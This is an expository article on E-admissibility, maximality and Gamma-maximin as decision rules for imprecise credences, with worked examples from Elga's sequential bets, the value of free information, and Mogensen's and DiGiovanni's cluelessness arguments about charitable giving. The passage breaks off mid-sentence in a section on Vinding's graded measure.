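# E-admissibility and other decision rules for imprecise probabilities

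## Three rules applied to one choice among three bets

E-admissibility is a rule for choosing among options when the evidence does not support exact probabilities. The standard advice in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to maximize expected value. An option's expected value is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of the state of the world that yields it. To calculate it, an agent needs a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, for each possible state. Without exact probabilities, an option has a range of expected values instead of one. The ranges of different options often overlap, so the standard advice no longer identifies a best option. The philosopher Isaac Levi of Columbia University proposed E-admissibility in 1974 as one way to address this problem. Maximality and Gamma-maximin are two others.

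### Why an agent might hold a set of probabilities

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Daniel Ellsberg devised the example, and Levi (1985) analyzed it in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, so a bet that pays $100 on red has an expected value of about $33. The probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the same bet on black has an expected value between $0 and about $67. Nothing known about the urn favors the midpoint, 1/3, over 1/4 or 1/2 as the probability of black. Levi held that an agent may see this clearly and conclude that "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

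Levi's alternative is to keep every probability function that the agent has no grounds to rule out. The resulting set is the agent's credal set, which many philosophers call a representor. One forerunner of the idea was John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ordered by size (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix*).

Levi also required a credal set to be convex, meaning that if two functions belong to it, so does every weighted average of them. He argued that these averages are possible resolutions of the conflict between the two functions, and that someone who has suspended judgment should not exclude them. This requirement is harder to defend than the rest of the theory, because two functions can agree that two events are independent while their average makes the events dependent. Suppose two functions both treat two coins as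 independent, but one gives each coin a 10% chance of heads and the other gives each a 90% chance. Their even average gives each coin a 50% chance of heads, but it gives two heads a 41% chance, when independence would require 25%.

A set of probability functions can represent two different conditions, which Levi spent decades trying to keep apart. In the first, which he called imprecise probability, the agent has, or is committed to having, a single exact probability but cannot say precisely what it is. The set then lists guesses about that probability. In the second, which he called indeterminate probability, there is no such exact probability. The agent endorses no single value, and every function in the set is permissible for calculating expected values. The wider literature uses "imprecise probabilities" for both.

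The difference affects what an agent may do. Suppose the agent is also offered a second pair of bets on the urn, $100 on red-or-yellow against $100 on black-or-yellow. Someone might choose red over black in the first pair and black-or-yellow in the second. No single probability function ranks both choices above their alternatives, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. An agent with one exact but partly known probability must therefore not choose this way, but an agent with indeterminate probabilities may, because each choice is best under some permissible function and the agent need not use the same function for both decisions.

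### The rules and the three bets

Levi set out the theory in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974, reprinted by Springer in 2016). E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one function in the credal set. Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley endorsed, rules out an option only if a single alternative dominates it, meaning that the alternative has higher expected value under every function in the credal set. Gamma-maximin selects the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest.

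In symbols, let C be the credal set and EV(a, P) the expected value of option a under the probability function P.

- E-admissibility permits a if there is a P in C such that, for every available option b, EV(a, P) ≥ EV(b, P).
- Maximality permits a if, for every available option b, there is a P in C such that EV(a, P) ≥ EV(b, P).
- Gamma-maximin permits a if, for every available option b, the minimum of EV(a, P) over C is at least the minimum of EV(b, P) over C.

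*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), by Schervish, Seidenfeld and two colleagues, including Levi, compares the three rules using a small example in which each gives a different result. There are two states, and the probability p of state 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Bet f pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Bet g pays 1 in state 2 and nothing in state 1. Option h pays 0.4 in either state. The payoffs are in units of utility, so the agent's attitude to money doesn't matter.

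The expected value of f is p, that of g is 1 − p, and that of h is always 0.4. Gamma-maximin selects only h, because the expected values of f and g can each fall to 0.25. E-admissibility selects f and g, because f is best when p is 0.5 or more and g is best when p is 0.5 or less. It rejects h because either p or 1 − p is always at least 0.5, so no function in the credal set gives h the highest expected value. Maximality permits all three bets because none dominates another. Bet h beats f when p is 0.25 and beats g when p is 0.75, while f and g each beat both other bets for some values of p in the range.

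If the sure payment rises to 0.6, h becomes E-admissible because it is best for every p from 0.4 to 0.6. At p = 0.5, for example, f and g are worth only 0.5 each. Bets f and g remain E-admissible, since f is best above 0.6 and g is best below 0.4. The table also covers a very low and a very high payment.

| Sure payment from h | Gamma-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | f, g (tied) | f, g | f, g |
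| 0.4 | h | f, g | f, g, h |
| 0.6 | h | f, g, h | f, g, h |
| 0.8 | h | h | h |

The two permissive rules differ only in the second row. Maximality treats payments of 0.4 and 0.6 alike. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, considered this insensitivity a point against the rule.

An E-admissible option must do at least as well as all its rivals under a single probability function, while a maximal option need only do at least as well as each rival under some function, which can differ from rival to rival. At a payment of 0.4, h does at least as well as f only if p is 0.4 or less, and at least as well as g, which is worth 1 − p, only if p is 0.6 or more. Each condition can be met, but not both together, so h is maximal but not E-admissible. Every E-admissible option is maximal, however, because no alternative beats it under the function that makes it best, and so none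 beats it under every function. With only two options, each has one rival and the two rules coincide, as Troffaes (2007) notes in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*. Troffaes also proves that every Gamma-maximin choice is maximal.

### What the rules have in common

When the credal set has a single member, all three rules reduce to maximizing expected value. They also all reject dominated options, though for Gamma-maximin this requires the credal set to be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which p runs from 0.4 to 0.75 but excludes 0.4. Bet f then has a higher expected value than h, the sure 0.4, under every function in the set. E-admissibility and maximality therefore still reject h, but Gamma-maximin ranks the two as equal because the lower limit of f's expected value is also 0.4.

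A bet is favorable under a rule if the rule requires taking it when the only alternative is not betting. Under each of the three rules, no finite set of favorable bets can produce a sure loss. Each favorable bet must have positive expected value under every function in the credal set, so their sum does too, whereas a set of bets that lost in every state would have negative expected value under every function. This guarantee is fairly weak. It covers only bets the agent accepts one at a time against doing nothing, and an agent who faces choices in sequence can run into other difficulties.

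### Levi's security test

E-admissibility often permits more than one option. Levi allowed the agent to choose among them by a further test, usually security, which selects the option with the highest minimum expected value. In the urn example, security favors red over black (a minimum of $33 against $0) and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow (a minimum of $67 against $33), a pattern that no single probability function supports.

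Levi's theory and Gamma-maximin give the same answers with the urn but different answers with the three bets. Levi applies security only to options that are E-admissible. Bets f and g are E-admissible and tie at a minimum of 0.25, so both remain open. Option h has a minimum of 0.4 but is excluded because it is not E-admissible. Gamma-maximin compares the minimums of all three options and so requires h. Walley's position falls between these, since he allowed security as a tiebreaker among maximal options. An agent who adopts that tiebreaker chooses h, because the option with the highest minimum of all the options is always maximal.

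Levi regarded the security test as an expression of the agent's values, not as pessimism about the probabilities. The agent applies it only once their beliefs can't narrow the choice any further. The test is optional, and an agent who uses it could compare options by their worst possible payoff instead of their minimum expected value.

Following both steps can lead to inconsistent choices. If g is removed from the menu, leaving only f and h (a sure 0.4), both are E-admissible and the security test selects h. If g is restored, h is no longer E-admissible and f is allowed again. This violates a common requirement on rational choice, that an option acceptable on a long menu should stay acceptable on any shorter menu that still includes it. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who defended choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value, cited their rule's freedom from such reversals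 as an advantage. Levi admitted the reversals but denied that they are a fault. The requirement makes sense if choices reveal a ranking of the options from better to worse, and on Levi's view an agent with indeterminate probabilities has no such ranking.

### Checking for E-admissibility by computer

In a two-state problem, one can find the E-admissible options by plotting each option's expected value as a line against the probability of one state and looking for the highest line at each point. Troffaes shows how to do this without the drawing, using an example with six gambles on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%.

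| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality, Gamma-maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | none |

Gamble 5 is E-admissible only if it is the best choice for some probability of heads, p. It does at least as well as gamble 2 only when p is at least 0.4125, and at least as well as gamble 3 only when p is at most 0.35. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so gamble 5 is not E-admissible. Gamble 3 is E-admissible because it is best at p = 0.5, for instance.

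The method works for any finite number of states and options. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. Bounds on the credal set add further linear inequalities, and each rival option adds one more, because an expected value is a weighted sum of the unknowns. Finding numbers that satisfy all these constraints is a linear program, which standard software can solve. A solution is a probability function under which the option is best, and if none exists, the option is not E-admissible. Each option needs one program, so the coin example needs six. Maximality requires a separate minimization for each ordered pair of options, or thirty in this example, though each one is smaller.

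Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, start from options that the agent has already rejected from various menus, rather than from bounds on probabilities. They keep every probability function compatible with those rejections and compute which options in a new menu are E-admissible. The resulting credal set need not be convex, so their algorithm divides it into convex pieces and solves a linear program for each piece until it finds a suitable probability function or runs out of pieces.

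### Recovering a credal set from forecasts

If an agent's choices depend on its credal set, an observer should be able to infer the set from the choices. How well this works depends on the agent's decision rule. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent who must forecast an event and is penalized for inaccuracy. The penalty is strictly proper, meaning that an agent with one exact probability minimizes the expected penalty only by reporting that probability. A familiar example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

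Suppose the agent's credal set contains just two probabilities for the event, 0.2 and 0.8. Under E-admissibility only 0.2 and 0.8 are permissible forecasts, so the observer can recover the set. Under maximality every forecast from 0.2 to 0.8 is permissible, and the observer cannot tell this agent from one whose credal set is the whole interval. Gamma-maximin yields a single forecast, which depends partly on the choice of penalty: 0.5 with the Brier score and about 0.58 with another strictly proper penalty that Schervish and colleagues describe. E-admissibility keeps its advantage over maximality even when the credal sets have no gaps. The 2003 paper had already presented two convex credal sets that differ by one boundary point, for which E-admissibility gives different verdicts on a choice among three options, whereas maximality gives the same verdict for both sets on every menu.

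## Bets offered in sequence and the value of free information

The three rules protect an agent from accepting a set of favorable bets that together lose money in every state, but they don't offer the same protection against turning down a sure gain. Elga (2010) used this gap to argue against imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*.

### Elga's two bets

Let H be a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose an agent's credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A bookmaker offers bet A and then, as soon as the agent has decided, bet B. The agent knows all this in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing about H between the two offers. An agent who takes both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true.

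If p is the probability of H, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which falls from $12.50 at p = 0.1 to −$5 at p = 0.8. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which rises from −$7.50 to $10 over the same range. Each bet is therefore better than refusing it under some functions in the credal set and worse under others. E-admissibility and maximality, which coincide when there are only two options, permit the agent to refuse each bet. Gamma-maximin, applied to one bet at a time, requires both refusals because each bet's lowest expected value is negative. An agent who refuses both bets gives up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

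Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets. An agent with an exact credence p always does, since A is favorable when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4. Elga admits he has no further argument for the premise and asks the reader to imagine someone refusing both bets.

Elga then argues by elimination, first rejecting the rules that allow both refusals and then considering stricter ones. One such rule is to bet as if one's credence were the midpoint of its range, here 0.45. An agent who followed it would value a ticket that pays $100 on H at exactly $45, so evidence too thin to fix an exact credence would somehow fix an exact price. Another proposal is that refusing A narrows the agent's credence in H to between 0.6 and 0.8, which makes B favorable. Elga objects that the agent has learned nothing about the weather, and that by the same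 logic, people who put on a rain poncho should become confident that it will rain. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires exact credences, though the evidence may leave more than one exact credence reasonable.

### Reasoning back from the second bet

The case against Gamma-maximin assumes that the agent considers bet A without thinking about bet B. An agent who knows that B is coming can use backward induction, working out what they would do at the last choice and taking that as given when making the earlier one. If the agent has accepted A, adding B turns a gamble whose lowest expected value is −$5 into a sure $5, so Gamma-maximin requires accepting B. If the agent has refused A, B's lowest expected value is −$7.50, so the rule requires refusing it. The first choice is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, and the agent accepts A and then B.

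In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that an agent who combines Gamma-maximin with backward induction accepts at least one of the bets, whatever the range of their credence in H. If the lowest credence is above 0.4, B is favorable by itself, so the agent will accept it after refusing A. If the lowest credence is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a minimum expected value of at most zero, while accepting A has a minimum of at least $5. This defense requires the agent to be certain that they will choose rationally at the second bet, remember the first choice and keep the same credences about H. Chandler argues that Elga gives no reason to demand the same behavior from agents who lack this certainty.

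Backward induction does not stop the two permissive rules from allowing the agent to refuse both bets. Whether or not the agent has accepted A, both answers to B are E-admissible, so the agent cannot use the rule to predict their later choice. If they think they are equally likely to accept B whatever they do now, the decision about A depends on A alone, and refusing it is best at p = 0.8. When B arrives, refusing it is best at p = 0.1. Chandler proves this with a credal set of two functions, one giving H probability 0 and the other probability 1. The preprint names the wrong function as the one that favours refusing A, but the result stands. When H is certain, refusing A has an expected payoff of 7.5, compared with −2.5 for accepting it.

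Adding Levi's security test to E-admissibility changes the result. The test is to choose the E-admissible option with the highest minimum expected value. When there are only two options, this gives the same answer as Gamma-maximin. Each step of Elga's problem has two options, so an agent who uses the test and reasons backward also accepts both bets.

### Judging whole plans

Levi had already answered a version of the problem raised by Walley, in which an agent turns down two gambles, each offered against nothing, that would together have produced a sure gain. Levi replied that an agent who foresees both choices should consider them together. An agent who does not foresee the second has no problem to address, and one who is unsure can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Elga nevertheless reads Levi as allowing an agent to refuse both bets, and quotes a 1985 passage in support. But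 that passage is about choices in "two distinct hypothetical contexts", not two bets that the agent knows are coming.

Considered together, the two bets give the agent four plans.

| Plan | Expected value | Range | Where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | $5 | p from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept only A | 15 − 25p | −$5 to $12.50 | p of 0.4 or less |
| Accept only B | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 to $10 | p of 0.6 or more |
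| Refuse both | 0 | $0 | nowhere |

Accepting both bets dominates refusing both, so all three rules reject the last plan. E-admissibility and maximality permit the other three plans, and Gamma-maximin selects the first.

This reply also runs into a problem at the second bet. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has refused A. To follow any of the permissible plans, she must now accept B, though she could have refused B if it had been the only bet on offer. The possible gains and losses from B are the same in both situations, so Elga denies that rationality can require her to accept it in only one of them. A defender of plans has to say that an earlier choice can bind an agent even when they would lose nothing they care about by going back on it, a view known as resolute choice. Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.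 The comparison seems unfair, since people who keep their plans avoid the loss that Elga considers irrational.

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, have discussed a rule of this kind called dynamic strong maximality. The agent uses the credal set to find the permissible plans and then picks one. Judging whole plans can rule out options that look permissible when the agent judges each act separately. One contributor imagines advising a friend who will donate $1,000 to a cause by default, $2,000 if told that the cause is good and nothing if told that it is bad. The adviser can do some research, which is equally likely to turn up a slight point for or against the cause.

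Suppose the value of each $1,000, v, lies anywhere from −10 to 10, and the research will raise or lower it by 1. Saying nothing is worth v. Praising the cause after a good finding and criticizing it after a bad one is worth half of 2(v + 1), or v + 1, so it dominates silence. Even after the research, the adviser cannot say whether the cause does more good than harm. The rule still permits praising the cause whatever the research shows, because that plan is worth 2v, which is best when v is high. The participant found this odd because an adviser whose other values favor silence might end up giving unconditional praise, although praise is not better than silence under every function.

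Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, defends another rule that gives Elga's verdict on the two bets, but then constructs a more elaborate series of choices that is harder for imprecise credences to handle. A July 2026 post on an effective altruism forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, relies on Elga's paper to set aside an argument that no action has an impartial altruistic justification. Given the replies above, the two bets alone are not enough to support that step.

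### Paying to avoid free information

For an agent with a single probability function, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the agent can ignore it. This can fail for an agent whose credal set contains more than one probability function.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and let X be an independent event whose probability, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. A ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. Its expected profit is 0.1 for every value of q, so all three rules require the agent to buy it. Before the agent buys, a bystander offers to reveal whether the statement "heads if and only if X" is true.

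The statement is true if the coin lands heads and X happens, which has probability q/2, or if the coin lands tails and X does not happen, which has probability (1 − q)/2. Its total probability is therefore 1/2 whatever q is. If the agent learns that the statement is true, the probability of heads becomes q/2 divided by 1/2, or q, and if the agent learns that it is false, the probability becomes 1 − q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, in both cases the agent's credence in heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, which is called dilation.

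The ticket's expected profit now ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, so Gamma-maximin requires refusing it. The agent can foresee that it will refuse the ticket whatever the answer is. The decision is worth 0.1 without the information and nothing with it, so the agent would pay up to 0.1 to avoid learning the answer.

E-admissibility and maximality permit both buying and refusing after either answer, so the value of learning depends on what the agent expects to do next. An agent who expects to refuse either way loses 0.1 by learning and should avoid it. An agent who expects to buy either way loses nothing. For an agent who expects to buy only if the statement is true, learning is worth q/2 − 0.2, compared with 0.1 for not learning. Learning is better if q is above 0.6 and worse if q is below 0.6, so both options are permissible. The two rules allow agents to avoid free information without requiring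 all of them to do so. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele prefer such rules to ones that make avoidance obligatory.

Teddy Seidenfeld, one of Levi's collaborators, used the harm from free information to argue for E-admissibility over Gamma-maximin. Gamma-maximin ranks all the options from best to worst, but it violates the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an agent should already prefer one option to another if they would prefer it after learning that a statement is true and also after learning that it is false. In the coin example, Gamma-maximin ranks buying above refusing before the answer, but refusing above buying after either answer. The agent therefore has a reason to pay to avoid a later choice that they expect to get wrong by their present standards. E-admissibility gives up the complete ranking instead. After the answer, the agent does not prefer refusing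 to buying, so no preference has reversed.

Levi thought that an earlier version of this objection applied to Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who require the highest minimum expected value, but he was not convinced that it applied to Walley, who makes that test optional. The objection applies to Levi's own theory if the agent uses the security test. After the answer, buying and refusing are both E-admissible, and the test selects refusing because its minimum is 0, while buying has a minimum of −0.4. The same test secures the $5 in Elga's problem, but here it gives the agent a reason to pay to avoid learning the answer.

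### Measuring the value of information

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar 2026) is written for analysts who must decide whether further research is worth its cost. Under Gamma-maximin, the value of information is the highest minimum expected value of any plan that may respond to the information, minus the highest minimum expected value of any fixed action. Iskandar proves that this value is never negative if the agent may choose a plan that ignores the information. In the coin example, the plan "buy whatever the answer" has a minimum expected value of 0.1, so the information is worth zero.

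This result is compatible with paying for ignorance because Iskandar's agent chooses a plan in advance and keeps to it, whereas the agent in the coin example expects to reconsider. Iskandar also shows that the value of information can be negative if the agent must respond differently to different signals. In one example, this requirement lowers the best minimum expected value from 0 to −0.5.

Information can also be worth more under Gamma-maximin than under any single probability function in the credal set. Suppose one action pays 1 in the first of two states and −1 in the second, another does the reverse, and the first state can have any probability. Learning the state is worth at most 1 under a single probability function. It is worth 2 under Gamma-maximin, because each action has a minimum expected payoff of −1 and an informed agent always gets 1. If the agent may randomize between the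 actions, the value under Gamma-maximin falls to 1. In Iskandar's main application, a model of treatments for the side effects of chemotherapy, perfect information is worth between £84 and £514 per patient depending on the probability function, and about £189 under Gamma-maximin.

Iskandar calculates no value for E-admissibility or maximality. These rules can permit several plans, so an analyst would need a further convention for choosing or reporting one to get a single number.

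### Choosing a strategy before the decision is known

Agents often don't know which decision they will face. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) ask whether a decision rule would then recommend the strategy of following that rule. They call a rule self-undermining if it forbids that strategy, and argue that no self-undermining rule can be correct.

Elga's bets can illustrate the problem without a sequence. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a broker will be offered bet A or bet B on the agent's behalf, and the agent must leave instructions. Refusing whichever bet is offered is worth nothing, while accepting it has an expected value of $2.50 under every probability function in the agent's set, because the two bets together pay $5 and each has a half chance of being offered. Gamma-maximin therefore requires the agent to tell the broker to accept, yet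 it would require an agent who knew which bet was on offer to refuse it. Pettigrew and colleagues show that Gamma-maximin undermines itself for certain kinds of uncertainty about the coming decision.

They find that E-admissibility and maximality do not undermine themselves in this strong sense, because each allows at least one strategy that agrees with its own advice. In the illustration, both rules allow the instruction to accept either bet but forbid the instruction to refuse either, although they permit each refusal separately. More generally, E-admissibility permits a strategy only if a single probability function supports all its choices, except those in decisions the agent is certain not to face. Maximality imposes the same requirement when the agent has exact probabilities for a sufficiently broad range of possible decisions. Choosing at random among the permitted options often fails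 this requirement. An earlier draft, *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023), had concluded that nearly all the rules for imprecise credences undermine themselves.

The revised result counts against Levi's claim that an agent may rely on different probability functions in different decisions. An agent who plans for many possible decisions would have to pick one function from the credal set and use it for all of them. Pettigrew and colleagues do not settle how this differs from maximizing expected value with one of several reasonable exact credences, which Elga's conclusion allows.

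## Bed nets or a child's wish: Mogensen's argument and the cluelessness debate

A donor who wants to do as much good as possible faces a harder problem than someone betting on an urn or tomorrow's weather. The bet is settled soon, but most of the gift's consequences may lie in the distant future, where nobody can check them.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means being unable to say which of two acts has better total consequences, because their long-run effects are too uncertain. Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that simple cluelessness is harmless but complex cluelessness may not be.

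Helping an old lady across the road is a case of simple cluelessness. The help delays both people by a few seconds, which delays others and eventually changes which children strangers conceive. What those children and their descendants do will almost certainly matter more than the help itself. These effects don't tend to cancel out, because the sum of many independent random steps usually drifts further from zero as steps are added. But for every story in which helping leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. An agent should give the two stories equal credence, so the unforeseeable effects don't change which act has the higher expected value.

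Complex cluelessness arises when an agent has specific reasons to expect good long-run effects from an act, other specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is paying for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and people disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetric, so the agent has no grounds for treating them as equally strong. Greaves explores modeling this state of mind with a credal set in which the best act differs from one member to another.

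Greaves doubts that maximality can explain why such choices feel uncomfortable, because it permits both acts, and people feel no discomfort when they must pick between two equally good options. Greaves finds it more promising to say that an act is definitely permitted if it is best under every function in the credal set, definitely forbidden if it is best under none, and otherwise neither. The definitely forbidden acts are then exactly those that E-admissibility rejects. (The preprint gives maximality as the condition for definite permission, but that would make both acts definitely permitted, which is the verdict Greaves wants to avoid.) Greaves also points out that choosing a job or a degree course has the same structure, yet few people find those choices deeply troubling.

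### Two charities

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation buys and distributes bed nets for about $4.50 each. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the nets saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500, and that, counting their other benefits, they did as much good as saving one such life for between $757 and $3,197.

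Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, tend to find this choice easy. The philosopher Peter Singer reasons that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this holds only if all else is equal.

Bed nets might increase the population, because more children survive, or reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. Studies using different methods disagree about how far births fall when child deaths fall. A larger population could damage the environment, but it could also produce more inventions, and some philosophers argue that extra lives worth living are good in themselves. Less malaria may also speed up economic growth, though here too the evidence conflicts.

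Changes in the environment and the pace of invention could in turn alter the risk of human extinction by a minute amount. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting this risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a donation that saves one child does more harm than good in expectation if it raises the probability of extinction by more than one in ten quadrillion.

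Mogensen infers that, under any reasonable probability function, long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that a rational agent's credal set should include at least one function that favors Make-A-Wish. Other functions in the set favor bed nets, so neither donation dominates the other, and maximality permits either. Mogensen expects similar results for GiveWell's other top charities. Projects aimed at the distant future probably fare no better, because nobody can observe whether they achieve their aims.

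Mogensen relies largely on intuition to support the claim that the credal set must be this wide, and does not claim to prove it. No accepted theory specifies how wide a set the evidence supports. One proposal is that credences should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open, but it fails for a coin drawn from an urn in which every coin biased toward one side has a counterpart equally biased toward the other. The coin could have any bias, yet the agent's credence in each side should be exactly one half. Mogensen thinks the intuition is strong enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny the claim.

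Mogensen claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out, not that it is correct. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

A critic could argue that we face only simple cluelessness about how bed nets affect the risk of extinction. If every route by which the nets might raise the risk has an equally plausible counterpart by which they might lower it, these effects cancel out and the choice depends on the lives saved. Mogensen's argument requires the routes through population, growth and invention to be specific enough to lack such counterparts.

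### A third charity

With two options, E-admissibility and maximality coincide, so Mogensen's conclusion follows from either rule. When the donor has more options, the two rules can permit different choices. Mogensen notes that a probability function that makes bed nets look harmful may favor some third program over Make-A-Wish. For example, if nets do harm by increasing the population, family planning programs that slow its growth should do good. Mogensen calls E-admissibility the liberal rule, while Greaves uses "liberal criterion" for maximality.

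As a made-up example, suppose that bed nets increase the population and that q, the probability that a larger population is harmful on balance, can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Donation | Expected value | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 13 − 20q | 9 | 3 | −3 |
| Family planning | 20q − 8 | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| Make-A-Wish | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Make-A-Wish beats bed nets when q is above 0.6 and beats family planning when q is below 0.45. Neither alternative dominates it, so maximality permits it. But no value of q is both above 0.6 and below 0.45, so Make-A-Wish is never the best of the three and E-admissibility forbids it. E-admissibility ruled out the sure payment of 0.4 for the same reason in the choice among three bets.

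Bed nets might do harm in several ways, but no single program has to address them all, because a different program may beat Make-A-Wish under each function. Mogensen doubts that suitable programs exist. Many sensible-looking programs have had no effect or made things worse, and family planning may have harmful side effects. If the credal set in the example also contains a function under which q is 0.8 and family planning backfires, Make-A-Wish is best under that function and E-admissible again. A donor therefore needs programs with well-understood effects to get more guidance from E-admissibility than from maximality, but the problem arose because such knowledge is scarce.

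### From two charities to every action

DiGiovanni (2026), in a forum post also called *Cluelessness*, extends the worry to all impartial comparisons of actions. The argument has three premises.

1. To justify preferring A to B on impartial altruistic grounds, people need reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favors A is not enough.
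2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no basis for expecting the idealized self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. This applies to informal best guesses as well as to exact expected values.
3. Their understanding of any two actions is that coarse, at least because of unawareness. They can describe many possible outcomes only vaguely, and others have never occurred to them.

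DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. DiGiovanni denies that the unknown consequences cancel out the way they do in the case of the old lady, arguing that discovering any new consideration should change people's views about what else they have missed, which breaks the symmetry. Effective altruists have also repeatedly found considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad, and DiGiovanni expects them to find more.

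The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Everyday decisions also involve vague models and missing information, yet DiGiovanni agrees that people are not clueless about them. The claimed difference is one of degree, in that people understand everyday mechanisms well enough to compare options without relying on arbitrary ways of filling in the details. Someone who thinks long-run forecasting is merely difficult can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion.

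The conclusion concerns pairs of actions, so it doesn't depend on whether we use maximality or E-admissibility. When more than two actions are available, E-admissibility may still exclude some of them. Elliott Thornley developed this possibility in a competition essay, using mixed options.

### Three objections

Some critics see no need for a credal set and would instead keep a single credence and add a measure of its sensitivity, such as how far it would probably move after a day's research. DiGiovanni objects that exact credences are arbitrary, since nothing supports one number over its neighbors. Adding a measure of sensitivity leaves the arbitrary number in place. The two approaches also differ on when an agent must follow new evidence. An agent whose credence is exactly 0.5 must follow even the slightest evidence, however unstable that credence is, while an agent whose credence ranges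 from 0.4 to 0.6 need not. Critics can reply that slight evidence is better than none.

Maximality also seems to permit nearly everything, because few options dominate others when the credal set is wide. Mogensen considers it an attraction that the rule doesn't require people to invent preferences. DiGiovanni adds that the verdict applies only to impartial altruistic reasons, so honesty and compassion can still guide a choice. He accepts that this doesn't help a donor whose only aim is the impartial good.

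A third complaint is that pairwise comparisons use only the extremes of the credal set. *A note against the maximality rule*, an entry in an August 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, gives the example of a pause in AI development. An agent's credence that a pause would reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. The agent can support a pause, oppose it or do nothing. Supporting it is best at 0.65 but worse than the alternatives at 0.45, so maximality permits all three options. The entry objects that the rule in effect replaces the interval with its two endpoints, and that an agent who thought the odds exactly even would get the same answer.

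E-admissibility is less open to this objection. Suppose that supporting a pause is worth 1 if a pause helps and −1 if it does not, that opposing it is worth the reverse, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If the credal set contains only 0.45 and 0.65 as probabilities that a pause helps, doing nothing is not best under either, so E-admissibility forbids it. If the set also contains every probability in between, doing nothing ties for best at 0.5 and is permissible. Maximality permits doing nothing in both cases.

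The interval's position relative to 0.5 also matters when new evidence arrives, even under maximality. The whole interval would rise above 0.5, and the agent would have to support a pause, if the evidence were more than about 1.2 times as likely if a pause helps as if it does not. The agent would have to oppose a pause only if the evidence were more than about 1.9 times as likely if a pause does not help as if it does.

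### Vinding's graded measure

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects to the sharp line between requiring a preference and not requiring one. Suppose that an option's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from just below zero to 1,000,000. Maximality permits doing nothing, however high the upper limit is. If a trivial piece of evidence then lifts the lower limit just above zero, the option becomes compulsory. E-admissibility has the same fault, because the two rules agree when there are only two options.

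Vinding would let preferences come in degrees and offers a formula as a simple illustration. If one option dominates, the agent fully favors it. Otherwise, the degree to which the agent favors A over B is

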